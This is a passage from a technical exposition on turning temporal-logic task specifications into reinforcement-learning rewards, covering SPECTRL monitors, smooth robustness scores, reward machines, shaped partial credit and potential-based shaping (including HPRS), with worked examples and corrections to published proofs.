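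The cost is that a positive score no longer proves success. A score for which it does is called sound. Take "achieve reach q" on two runs of 40 scored states. In the first, the robot stays 1.1 units from q throughout and fails, with 40 scores of −0.1. In the second, it comes within 0.9 units once and succeeds, with one score of 0.1 and 39 of −0.1. With k = 10, the different ways of replacing the maximum give:

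| Replacement for the maximum | Run that fails | Run that succeeds | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact maximum) | −0.1 | 0.1 | smoothness, credit for other terms |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.27 | 0.28 | soundness |
| Log-sum-exp, shifted down | −0.1 | −0.09 | credit for narrow successes |
| Softmax-weighted average | −0.1 | −0.07 | credit for narrow successes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −0.1 | 0.0025 | smoothness at zero, freedom of scale |

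The log-sum-exp scores the failed run 0.27 because it adds up forty near misses. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) corrects for this error by subtracting its largest possible value, which is ln(2)/k for two terms and ln(40)/k here. Gilpin and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the terms, where each aᵢ has weight e^(k·aᵢ). This average never exceeds the true maximum, and together with the log-sum-exp minimum it gives a smooth, sound score. Both remedies give the second run a negative score, although it succeeds. A larger k shrinks this error but brings back the sharp corners. *STLCG++* (2025), a library for computing STL scores inside gradient-based training, describes the common compromise of starting with a small k and raising it during training.

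*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) compares four pairings of smooth minimum and maximum and derives error bounds that help a user choose k. One of its new pairings gives the opposite guarantee, that a negative score proves the run fails. This is more useful for finding failures than for training a robot.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the worst term with averages over all terms. They first normalize the signals to lie between −1 and 1. For "and":

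```
all aᵢ > 0:  ((1 + a₁) · … · (1 + a_m))^(1/m) − 1
otherwise:   (1/m) · (sum of the negative aᵢ)
```

The rule for "or" mirrors this. In the table, the successful run's single positive score of 0.1 becomes 0.1/40. The sign is always right, and the size reflects every term. For the robots at m, we can treat the scores of the two legs as the two terms of an "and", divided by 10 to fit the range. The robot that reached q and came halfway back has 0.1 and −0.4, which gives −0.2. The robot that never got past m has −0.4 twice, which gives −0.4, so the first robot now gets credit for reaching q. But averaging also means that, with "achieve reach q", a robot that lingers near q scores higher than one that passes through, although the specification requires only a single state. Varnai and Dimarogonas also warn that rewarding every improved term can trap a learner in local optima on more complex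 tasks.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that no function A(a, b) for scoring "and" can be sound, smooth, and equal to a when both scores are a. If b > 0, soundness requires A to change sign as a passes through 0, so A(0, b) = 0. The slope of A in the b direction at the origin is therefore 0, and by the same argument so is its slope in the a direction. If A were smooth, its slope at the origin would then be 0 in every direction, but A(a, a) = a has slope 1. The log-sum-exp is smooth but fails the other two conditions. Varnai and Dimarogonas instead give up smoothness at some points and design an operator that rises whenever any one of several equal terms does. They report faster learning with it in a simulated case study.

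With any operator that has this property, the scores of "(b₁ and b₂) and b₃" and "b₁ and (b₂ and b₃)" can also differ, although the two formulas mean the same thing. The minimum always gives them the same score, and a program can update it one state at a time by storing a single number. This suits SPECTRL, which builds its monitor piece by piece from a nested formula. Kinks in the score are also less of a problem for SPECTRL than for a planner, because SPECTRL's learner compares the rewards of sampled runs and doesn't differentiate the score. Shadowing is a more serious problem for such a learner, and SPECTRL handles it mainly by giving separate credit for each finished subtask.

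### The score as the whole reward

Li and colleagues use a run's TLTL score as its reward. A TLTL predicate has the form f(s) < c, and its score is c − f(s). "Not" reverses the sign, "eventually" takes the maximum over time, and "always" takes the minimum. "Then" is scored over every ordered pair of moments, much as SPECTRL's sequence is scored over every cut. In an example from *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017), a number has to lie between 5 and 10 at some moment. Three states score −1, 1 and 2, so the run scores the maximum, 2.

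Li and colleagues give a single reward at the end of each run, because a later state can change the score of an earlier choice. Their learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, samples a batch of runs, weights each by the exponential of its score, and refits the policy to the weighted runs.

This reward depends on the order of events, but a policy that sees only the position gets the same input on both visits to (5, 0). If the policy is deterministic, it takes the same action both times, however long it is trained.

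Li and colleagues trained policies with separate parameters for each time step, which partly substituted for memory. Such a policy can head up at step 5 and down at step 15. But it tracks the time step rather than progress on the task, so if noise delays the robot, the policy may turn it back before it reaches q. The TLTL baseline that Jothimurugan and colleagues trained lacked even this substitute, since its single neural network took only the state as input.

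Another reviewer of the SPECTRL paper suggested that a small change, adding some history to the state, would give TLTL the memory it lacks. In the two-goal task, the "q visited" flag would provide that memory, and Li and colleagues kept a similar record for the hand-written rewards in their own three-goal task. But flags would not change the TLTL reward. The robot that visited q and came halfway back would still score −4, the same as the one that stopped at m.

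The learner maximizes the expected score rather than the probability of satisfying the task, so it can also end up with a policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 in half its runs and −0.1 in the other half, while another always scores 0.1. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.1, but it fails half the time and the second never fails. SPECTRL has the same problem, because its reward for a completed run is also a score.

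## Compiling the specification into a monitor

SPECTRL's compiler derives the monitor from the formula. It builds a two-state machine for each "achieve" and combines these machines according to the rest of the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues liken this to compiling a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, into a finite automaton.

### What a monitor contains

A monitor consists of:

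- a finite set of monitor states, with one initial state and at least one final state
- registers, each with a starting value
- transitions between monitor states, each with a guard and an update
- a reward formula for each final state

A guard is a yes-or-no test on the robot's state and the registers, and the monitor can take a transition only when the transition's guard holds. The update computes new register values from the same inputs. Every monitor state has a self-loop, a transition back to itself whose guard always holds, so the monitor can always stay in its current state.

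For "(achieve reach q; achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O", the compiler produces four monitor states, numbered 1 to 4 here. Registers x_q and x_p hold the scores for reaching q and p, and both start at 0. A third register, x_O, holds the lowest "avoid O" score so far and starts at infinity.

```
1 → 2   if near q               x_q ← score of "reach q"
2 → 3   if x_q > 0
2 → 4   if near p and x_q > 0   x_p ← score of "reach p"
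3 → 4   if near p               x_p ← score of "reach p"
```

every transition, self-loops included:  x_O ← min(x_O, score of "avoid O")
reward in state 4:                      min(x_q, x_p, x_O)
```

In state 1 the robot has not yet reached q. In states 2 and 3 it has reached q but not returned to p, and in state 4 it has done both.

The monitor takes one transition per step, which reads the robot's state before the move. A run with states s₀ to s_t therefore has t transitions, and none of them reads s_t, which the 2019 definition of success also leaves out. Jothimurugan's thesis counts this last state and gives the monitor one extra step to read it.

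### Building the monitor from the formula

For "achieve b", the compiler makes an initial state, a final state and a transition between them guarded by b. The transition stores b's score in a register, and the register's value is the reward.

For "φ ensuring b", the compiler keeps the monitor of φ and adds a register that starts at infinity. Every transition also lowers the register to the current score of b if that score is smaller, and the new reward is the minimum of φ's reward and the register. The self-loop on the final state updates the register too, so the robot from the earlier example, which finished at step 20 and entered O at step 30, earns 0.

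For "φ₁; φ₂", the compiler has to link the final states of the first machine to the second machine. A single transition to the second machine's initial state would add a step. For example, "achieve true; achieve true; achieve true", which earlier kept the robot near q for three states, would require five, because the monitor needs one state to finish each part and would need another for each of the two handovers.

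The compiler avoids this by copying every transition that leaves the second machine's initial state and attaching the copies to each final state of the first machine. The monitor can then enter the second machine and take that machine's first step at the same time. In the example, state 3 is the second machine's initial state. The transition from state 2 to state 4 is a copy of the transition from 3 to 4, and the transition from 2 to 3 is a copy of the self-loop on 3.

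Each copy has an additional guard requiring the first machine's reward to be positive. The copy's update saves that reward in a new register and resets the second machine's registers to their starting values. The reward for the whole sequence is the minimum of the saved value and the second machine's reward. The example above instead uses a separate register for each subtask, as in the diagram by Jothimurugan and colleagues, but gives the same rewards.

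For "φ₁ or φ₂", the compiler merges the two initial states into one. The self-loop on the merged state performs the updates of both machines, so a constraint on either branch applies from the first step. The merge is safe because neither machine can return to its initial state after leaving it, so a robot cannot start one branch, come back and finish the other.

Because of the merged state, the monitor for the task that offers (5, 10) or (10, 0) also commits to a branch only when the robot reaches one of the two places. Formulas that mean the same thing can therefore produce monitors that behave differently. Let A, B and C be "achieve" subtasks. The same runs satisfy "(A; B) or (A; C)" and "A; (B or C)", but the monitor for the first formula contains two copies of A, so the policy has to choose between B and C as soon as it counts A as done. If the policy chooses B and noise then pushes the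 robot to C's goal, the arrival counts only under the second formula, so an author should write shared beginnings only once.

These rules also determine the size of the monitor, which has two states for each "achieve", minus one for each "or". Reaching five goals in a fixed order takes 10 states. Visiting five places in any order takes 2 × 325 − 119 = 531 states when common beginnings are merged, while a reward machine drawn by hand needs 32 for the same task.

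### One run, step by step

The six-state run that scored 0.6 in the previous section passes through the monitor as follows:

| Robot's state | Monitor transition | x_q | x_p | x_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| (5, 0) | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (7.5, 5) | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (5, 9.6) | 1 → 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (7, 5) | 2 → 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 0.3) | 3 → 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

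The run ends at the second occurrence of (5, 0.3), with the monitor in state 4 and a reward of min(0.6, 0.7, 1) = 0.6. Starting near p has no effect, because no transition out of state 1 tests for p.

This is only one of the ways the monitor can process the run. It could stay in state 2 at (7, 5) and go straight to state 4 at (5, 0.3), for the same reward. It could also stay in state 1 to the end, despite the visit to q. There are six possibilities in all, of which two end in state 4 and four never reach a final state.

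The choice can also change the reward. Suppose the robot visits (5, 9.2) one step before (5, 9.6). The point (5, 9.2) is 0.8 from q, so it scores 0.2 and the guard from state 1 to state 2 holds. If the monitor moves to state 2 then, x_q is set to 0.2 for the rest of the run, which earns min(0.2, 0.7, 1) = 0.2. If it waits one more step, x_q becomes 0.6 and the run earns 0.6.

Jothimurugan and colleagues let the policy choose, at each step, a velocity and one of the monitor's transitions whose guards currently hold. The policy outputs a score for each transition out of the current monitor state, and the monitor takes the permitted transition with the highest score. At (5, 9.2), the next state isn't guaranteed to be better, because noise may push the robot away from q while it waits. If time is short, the robot should move on at once.

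Making the monitor move on as soon as the guard holds would remove the choice, but in some tasks it would make a successful run look like a failure. For example, the earlier robot satisfies "achieve reach q; (achieve reach p ensuring avoid O)" by reaching q at step 10, crossing O at steps 14 to 16 and then returning to p. If the monitor enters the second machine at step 11, the "avoid O" register falls to 0 during the crossing and the run gets a reward of 0. If the monitor stays in the first machine's final state until step 17, the register is initialized when the robot is outside O, and the run gets a positive reward.

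A program could instead track all the possibilities at once. For "q, then p, never in O", it could store, for each monitor state, the best value that any way of reaching that state has secured so far, and it would then find the score of 0.6 without making any choices. But the policy would have to work from four numbers instead of being told which subtask it is on.

### The augmented environment

The monitor and the robot's environment together form a new environment for the learner. An augmented state consists of the robot's state, the monitor state and the register values. An augmented action consists of an ordinary action and a monitor transition. The robot moves with the same probabilities as before, and the monitor adds no randomness.

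The reward for a whole run now depends only on its last augmented state. If the monitor ends in a final state, the reward is the value of that state's formula, and otherwise it is −∞. This reward distinguishes the two runs from the first section that contain the same steps in a different order. The successful run can end in state 4, but the other reaches q only at step 20 and never returns to p, so it cannot get beyond state 3.

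Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when at least one augmented version of it earns a positive reward. An augmented version makes the same moves as the original run and adds a choice of monitor transitions. The proof goes through the four constructs:

- For "achieve b", the monitor can reach its final state exactly when b holds in one of the states it reads, and the stored score is then positive.
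- For "φ ensuring b", the minimum is positive exactly when φ's reward and every score of b are positive.
- For "φ₁; φ₂", the step at which the monitor leaves the first machine is the cut that the definition of a sequence asks for.
- For "φ₁ or φ₂", the first transition out of the merged state picks the branch.

The same argument shows that for a successful run, the best reward over all augmented versions equals the run's score. For an unsuccessful run, they can differ greatly. If the robot goes to m and waits there, the run scores −4, but all its augmented versions earn −∞.

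The theorem guarantees only that a suitable augmented version exists. A positive reward proves that the robot did the task, but a robot can also do the task and receive −∞ because the policy never triggered the monitor's next transition. Counting positive rewards can therefore underestimate the satisfaction probability.

The −∞ causes a further problem in the robot's environment. The noise there is Gaussian, so there is always some chance that it will push the robot off course and leave the task unfinished. Even a small chance of this makes the expected reward −∞ for every policy, so a learner could not use it to rank policies. For training, Jothimurugan and colleagues replace the −∞ with finite partial credit.

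### What the monitor's shape rules out

Jothimurugan and colleagues also prove several facts about the shape of every compiled monitor:

- The only cycles are self-loops.
- The final states are exactly those with no transitions to other states.
- The initial state leads to every other state, and every state leads to some final state.
- At most one transition connects any state to any other.

Because the monitor no longer has cycles, it never goes back to an earlier subtask. This does no harm when the goals have a fixed order, since a visit to q still counts whatever the robot does next. But if the arm that has to hold, lift and move a block drops it after the monitor has recorded "HoldingObj", the monitor keeps waiting for "LiftedObj", although the arm now has to pick up the block again. The policy can still recover because its input includes the block's position, but the monitor state doesn't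 help it. The lack of cycles also prevents the robot from earning credit for the same subtask twice by going back and forth.

The compiler does not create a failure state. Every monitor state has at least a nominal path to a final state, so the monitor can record a collision only in a register. Once x_O drops to 0, it cannot rise again and the run cannot succeed, but the run continues until time is up.

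### Does a constraint stop the robot midway?

In the running example, "ensuring avoid O" applies to the whole sequence. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe state 3 as an intermediate state that checks the constraints before the robot continues. Accordingly, in the diagram in Jothimurugan's thesis, the transition from state 2 to state 3 has the guard min(x_q, x_O, fuel register) > 0.

The construction rules do not produce this guard. In the 2019 appendix, "ensuring" adds a register, updates it on every transition and includes it in the final reward, but leaves the guards unchanged. The compiler builds the inner sequence before it applies "ensuring", so the only value available to check at the handover is x_q. By these rules, state 3 is the initial state of the second machine and checks no constraint. The thesis repeats both the rules and the diagram, so the mismatch remains.

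The two versions differ for a robot that drives through O on the way to q and then goes around it on the way back:

- Under the rules, the monitor moves through states 2 and 3 to state 4, and the run earns 0.
- Under the diagram, the monitor gets stuck in state 2, and the run earns −∞.

If the robot instead crosses O on the way back, after the monitor has entered state 3, both versions give it 0. So even in the diagram, the check applies only until the monitor leaves state 2.

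The theorem holds either way, because neither 0 nor −∞ is positive, but the difference is large for a learner. Under the rules, as with the plain score, a run that drives through the obstacle ranks above one that avoids it but stops short of p.

A user who wants the earlier check can get it by writing the constraint twice:

```
((achieve reach q ensuring avoid O); achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O
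```

The same runs satisfy this formula. But the first machine's reward now includes its own "avoid O" register, and the handover requires that reward to be positive, so a robot that hits O on the first leg cannot start the next subtask. So constraints do affect guards when another subtask follows the "ensuring" in a sequence.

### Monitors and reward machines

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and others introduced in 2018, are close relatives of these monitors. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot gets the coffee. From u₁, reaching the office ends the attempt with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with no reward.

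The transitions of a reward machine depend on which facts are currently true, such as "at the office", and each combination of machine state and facts has exactly one next state. The learner therefore never chooses a transition, and its set of actions stays the same.

Someone who writes a reward machine can include things that SPECTRL's compiler never generates, such as the failure state in the coffee example, a way back to an earlier subtask or a loop that never ends. Each machine state can also have its own reward function of the robot's state and action, so the designer could reward the robot for approaching q in one machine state and p in the next. But the designer has to write all of this by hand.

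Without registers, a reward machine cannot store how close the robot came to O. To approximate the final reward of 0.6, the machine's designer could round the clearance to, for example, ten levels and copy every machine state for each level. Rounding two more registers in the same way would multiply the number of states by another hundred.

Registers let a SPECTRL monitor give rewards that a finite-state machine cannot, but they do not extend the range of tasks. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) states that reward machines can express everything that LTLf can. LTLf covers every SPECTRL formula, so for each formula there is a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for exactly the successful runs. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine cannot count how many times the robot has visited a state. A SPECTRL register could do so in principle, since the definition allows any update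 function, but the compiler generates only updates that store, reset or take a minimum.

Reward machines don't have to be written by hand. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, propose them as a common form into which software can translate several formal languages, including LTL. The translation goes through deterministic finite automata, which have exactly one next state for every input from each state (*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). For tasks that a finite run can settle, the resulting machine gives a reward of 1 on a transition that completes the formula and 0 on all others (*Skill Machines*, 2022).

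These rewards are sparse, but the SPECTRL reviewer pointed out that Camacho and colleagues also shape them. Their method assigns a value to each machine state and rewards the learner for moving to a better one. The learner is rewarded for reaching q but not for getting closer to it, because the machine state doesn't change on the way.

Because these translated machines are deterministic, the learner doesn't have to decide when a subtask is done. But the machine has to track every point where one subtask may have ended and the next begun, and in the worst case a deterministic automaton needs exponentially more states than a nondeterministic one for the same pattern. SPECTRL's monitor grows only in proportion to the formula's size, but the policy has to learn when to move to the next subtask as well as where to go.

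## Turning the monitor into a shaped reward

The monitor gives unfinished runs a reward of −∞. Because noise can leave any run unfinished, every policy has an expected reward of −∞, even one that finishes 99 runs out of 100. The reward would be of little use without noise too, because nearly every policy fails early in training and −∞ doesn't distinguish a robot that turned back just short of p from one that never moved.

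Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore give unfinished runs a finite reward, using a default formula that the user can extend or modify.

### Partial credit for an unfinished run

A run that ends in a final monitor state keeps its reward. For a run of T steps that ends in any other monitor state z, the shaped reward is:

```
max over i ≤ j < T of α(s_j, z, v_j)  +  2·C_u·(d − D)  +  C_l
```

- i is the step at which the monitor entered z, and s_j and v_j are the robot's state and the register values at step j.
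- α measures how close the monitor is to leaving z. To compute it, take every transition from z to another monitor state, score its guard with the usual minimums and maximums, and keep the highest score. It is positive exactly when the monitor could move on.
- d is the length of the longest path from the initial monitor state to z, not counting self-loops, and D is the largest such length for any monitor state.
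- C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of α in all non-final states.
- C_l is a number lower than the reward of any run that reaches a final state.

The method requires C_u and C_l as inputs. In the task of going to q and back to p without entering O, the longest path runs through monitor states 1, 2, 3 and 4, so D = 3. C_u = 15 is enough as long as the robot stays within 16 units of its target. C_l can be −1, because a run that reaches state 4 never gets less than 0.

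Suppose a robot never reaches q but comes within 4 units of it. Its best score for "reach q" is 1 − 4 = −3 and d is 0, so its shaped reward is −3 + 30 × (0 − 3) − 1 = −94. Another robot reaches q, moves on to the second subtask and comes within 6 units of p. The monitor is in state 3, where d is 2, so the shaped reward is −5 + 30 × (2 − 3) − 1 = −36. The run that the monitor scored 0.6 still gets 0.6.

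| Monitor state at the end | d | Possible rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, q not reached | 0 | −106 to −76 | within 4 of q: −94 |
| 2, q reached | 1 | −76 to −46 | reached q with a score of 0.6: −60.4 |
| 3, heading for p | 2 | −46 to −16 | within 6 of p: −36 |
| 4, finished | 3 | above −1 | 0.6 |

Unlike in the other states, the robot's position has no effect on α in state 2. The monitor can leave state 2 as soon as x_q is positive, which is always true there, so α equals x_q. A policy that keeps the monitor in state 2 therefore gets no credit for approaching p. It gets about 30 more reward by moving the monitor to state 3, where it starts to get credit for approaching p.

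This reward corrects the worst fault of the plain score. The plain score gave −4 to the robot that stopped at m (halfway to q), −4 to the robot that reached q and came back as far as m, and −5 to the robot that reached q and waited there. If the policy moves the monitor on after the visit to q, their shaped rewards are −95, −35 and −40.

Because of the maximum over j, a robot keeps the credit for its closest approach even if it drifts away afterwards. The 2019 formula has a small gap when the monitor enters z on the last step, because then i = T and there is no j to take the maximum over. A programmer has to fill in a value, for example by including the last state in the maximum.

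Collisions don't affect the partial credit in this monitor because no guard tests x_O. They do affect it if the specification includes the constraint twice, as in the earlier formula that stops the robot after a collision on the first leg. Every transition out of state 2 then requires a positive "avoid O" score. If the robot has hit O, α is 0 in state 2, so the robot gets −61 however close it comes to p.

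### The theorem on the order of runs

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove two facts about any two augmented runs:

1. If the first run has a higher unshaped reward than the second, it also has a higher shaped reward.
2. If both runs end in non-final monitor states, and the first run's state has the larger d, then the first run's shaped reward is at least as high.

For the first part, the run with the higher unshaped reward must have reached a final state, because nothing is lower than −∞. If the other run also reached one, shaping changes neither reward. If it didn't, its monitor state has d ≤ D − 1, since every non-final state leads to some final state by at least one more transition. Its α is at most C_u, so its shaped reward is at most

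```
C_u − 2·C_u + C_l  =  C_l − C_u
```

This is no higher than C_l, and every run that reaches a final state gets more than C_l.

For the second part, let d and d′ be the two path lengths, so that d ≥ d′ + 1. The first run's α is at least −C_u, which gives it a shaped reward of at least

```
−C_u + 2·C_u·(d′ + 1 − D) + C_l  =  C_u + 2·C_u·(d′ − D) + C_l
```

The right-hand side is the most that the second run can get. (The published proof prints d′ − 1 where it needs d′ + 1.)

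The factor 2C_u makes the ranges in the table meet without overlapping, because α can vary by that much within one monitor state. The proof also requires d to be the length of the longest path. The shortest paths to states 3 and 4 both have two transitions, because the monitor can jump from 2 to 4. If d were the length of the shortest path, a run stuck in state 3 would get no deduction.

Because the shaped reward uses longest paths, it can favor a run that is further from completing the task when "or" joins branches of different lengths. Suppose the robot can either reach one nearby place or visit three distant ones in order. A run that has finished the first of the three visits gets a higher shaped reward than one that stopped just outside the nearby place. This is consistent with the theorem because both runs are unfinished and have the same unshaped reward.

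### Why ordering runs does not order policies

If the environment is deterministic and has a single starting state, a deterministic policy always produces the same run, so ranking the runs also ranks the policies. Jothimurugan and colleagues limit their claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy to deterministic environments. For stochastic ones, they report that shaping works well in practice. Their robot moves with random noise, so the guarantee does not cover it.

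When outcomes are random, a learner maximizes average reward, so ranking individual runs correctly is not enough. Suppose one policy takes a fast route that completes the task half the time, with a reward of 0.6, and otherwise never gets within 4 units of q. A second policy takes a slow route that always reaches q but then has time to get only within 6 units of p.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Average shaped reward |
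|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 50% | (0.6 − 94) / 2 = −46.7 |
| Slow route | 0% | −36 |

A learner that maximizes the shaped reward picks the slow route, which never succeeds. It would pick the fast route only if that route succeeded more than 61% of the time. A smaller C_u hardly changes this. With C_u = 9, which still covers both runs, the averages are −28.7 and −24.

Lowering C_l helps, and it is allowed because C_l only has to be below the rewards of finished runs. With C_l = −1,000, the two kinds of failure get −1,093 and −1,035, and the fast route has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than about 5% of the time. As C_l falls, the ranking of policies by expected reward approaches their ranking by probability of reaching a final monitor state.

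But a run can reach a final state without satisfying the specification. One that goes to q and back through O also ends in state 4, with a reward of 0. A policy that drives through the obstacle every time therefore averages 0. A policy that completes the task cleanly in 98% of its runs, earning 0.6, and gets −36 in the rest averages 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 36 = −0.13, so the learner should prefer to collide every time. Lowering C_l makes this worse, because it increases the penalty for not finishing but not the penalty for a collision.

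These faults matter less when some policy can succeed reliably. In the example, the robot starts 10 units from q, so an unfinished run gets at least −100, ignoring extreme noise. A policy that never reaches the final state gets at most −30. Any policy that succeeds more than 70% of the time therefore scores higher on average than every policy that never finishes.

Even in a deterministic environment, the theorem applies to the best policy and doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must pass through either of two corners on the way to its goal, one of which has no direct route onward. A typical reward gives both corners about the same credit because the formula contains no information about the walls. A learner that reaches the wrong corner first may struggle to get further.

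### Shaping with a potential

An older kind of shaping preserves the order of policies, including in random environments. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, choose a function Φ of the state, the potential, and add the following to the reward for each move from s to s′:

```
F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Without discounting, the shaping terms cancel along a run and leave only Φ of the last state minus Φ of the first, so a robot that goes round in a loop gains no net shaping reward from it.

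Other bonuses do not have this property. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives an example of a small world in which a bicycle receives a reward of −1 for each move and 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for certain moves in the right direction and no matching penalty for moves back, the bicycle earns more by circling than by reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal, every move back incurs a penalty of 3.

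To prove this, let Q(s, a) be the best expected total reward after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state, s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γ·Φ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the same equation for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), with F added to the reward. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. It also lowers the value of any fixed policy by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

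Ng and his coauthors also prove a converse, that if nothing more is known about the environment, any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing every reward change that preserves a given task's optimal policies.

The potential can track subtasks much as SPECTRL's d does. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a final square, and the state records which flags it already has. The potential is

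```
Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t
```

where n is the number of subgoals done and t estimates the number of steps from the start to the final square. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. The ideal potential would be the best expected reward obtainable from each state. No future reward would then be left for the learner to estimate, but finding that potential amounts to solving the task.

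The cancellation leaves one loose end, the potential of the last state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that after N steps

```
shaped total = original total + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)
```

The term Φ(s_0) is the same for every policy, but the policy influences where the run ends. In Grześ's example, an agent can end the run in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000 or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with reward 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends fixes this. If runs stop after a fixed number of steps, any state can be the last, but it keeps its usual potential when a run passes through it without ending.

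SPECTRL's own learner would gain nothing if the partial credit were made safe in this way, by using it as a potential on augmented states and setting it to zero at the end. Jothimurugan and colleagues use augmented random search, which compares the total rewards of whole runs. With the potential at zero at the end, shaping shifts all the totals by the same amount, so a robot that almost got back to p would again have the same total as one that never moved. Potential-based shaping helps algorithms that learn from the reward at each step. To guide a learner that uses only totals, partial credit must change those totals, which may also change the order of policies.

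Many practical methods accept that risk. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains language models to carry out long tasks on websites, argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely tractable in large environments because the true potentials are unknown, and it uses progress rewards without the guarantee. This argument conflates preserving the optimum with speeding up learning. Any potential preserves the optimum, but it is hard to find one that also speeds up learning.

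### HPRS: safety first, then the target, then comfort

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, built potentials from a small task language that they describe as an extension of languages such as SPECTRL. They call the method HPRS. It has four kinds of requirement, each about a predicate p:

- "ensure p" requires p in every state.
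- "achieve p" requires p at least once.
- "conquer p" requires the robot to reach p and stay there until the end.
- "encourage p" asks for p as often as possible, but a run can succeed without it.

In HPRS, "ensure" expresses safety, "achieve" and "conquer" express the target, and "encourage" expresses comfort. In the driving example, the car must never hit a wall, must complete a lap, and should if possible keep to the center of the track and steer smoothly. HPRS orders these requirements by importance, not by time. A task has exactly one target, so HPRS cannot state "q, then p" directly.

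The unshaped reward is 1 for each step that ends in the target and 0 otherwise. A run ends when it reaches an "achieve" target, violates a safety requirement or runs out of time. Each requirement then gets a score r between 0 and 1. For safety, r is 1 if the predicate holds and 0 if it doesn't. For the other kinds, r is 1 if the predicate holds and falls in proportion to the shortfall, down to 0 at the worst possible value. The potential is a sum in which the scores of all more important requirements multiply each term:

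```
Ψ(s) = sum over requirements φ of  r(φ, s) · (product of r(φ′, s) over all φ′ more important than φ)
added reward = Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)
```

Suppose a robot only has to reach q and stay out of O, and the worst possible score for "reach q" is −15. At the start, the robot is 10 units away with a score of −9, so r is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4 and Ψ is 1 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4. At the waypoint m = (3, 5), the score is −4 and Ψ is 1.73, so the robot has earned 0.33 by moving to m. If the robot enters O, the safety score drops to 0, which also makes the target's term 0, so Ψ falls to 0. A comfort term would be multiplied by the target's score, so it would count for more as the robot got closer to q.

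*HPRS*, the 2025 journal version by Berducci and colleagues, proves that this shaping preserves the optimal policy when there is no discounting. The proof follows the one above but omits the condition that the potential be zero where a run ends. This omission matters because HPRS's potential is highest at the target. Suppose one policy reaches q half the time and hits O the other half, while another always stops safely 2 units from q and waits there.

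| Policy | Unshaped average | HPRS average | Average with Ψ = 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches q half the time, else hits O | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Always stops 2 units short | 0 | 0.53 | −1.4 |

With the formula as published, the second policy ranks higher, although it never earns the unshaped reward. Many people would prefer a robot that stops short to one that crashes half the time, and HPRS puts safety first for that reason. But this preference comes from the shaping, not the unshaped reward, and the proof is supposed to show that shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal.

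Comfort raises a related problem. Without discounting, the added rewards total Ψ at the end minus Ψ at the start. A car that steers jerkily for a whole lap and smoothly only in the last state therefore gets the same total as one that steers smoothly throughout. If shaping left the order of policies unchanged, the "encourage" requirements could not make a smooth lap better than a jerky one, because the unshaped reward does not depend on comfort.

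In their classic-control experiments, however, Berducci and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99. If they kept the published formula, without γ, the added reward splits into two parts:

```
Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)  =  [0.99·Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)]  +  0.01·Ψ(s′)
```

The bracketed term is proper potential-based shaping. The remainder is a small reward at every step for being in a state with high potential. The proof does not cover this remainder, which is also the part that rewards comfort along the way.

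HPRS has a practical advantage over SPECTRL because it gives a reward at every step. SPECTRL's shaped reward is a single number for a whole run, so the learner can't tell from it which of the 40 actions helped.

### Which specifications a reward can capture

The faults above come from particular ways of building a reward, which leaves open whether a faithful translation exists at all. Jothimurugan's thesis notes that researchers had proposed many translations from logic to rewards without formally defining when one is meaningful. The natural requirement is that any policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the specification, and that the reward can be built without knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

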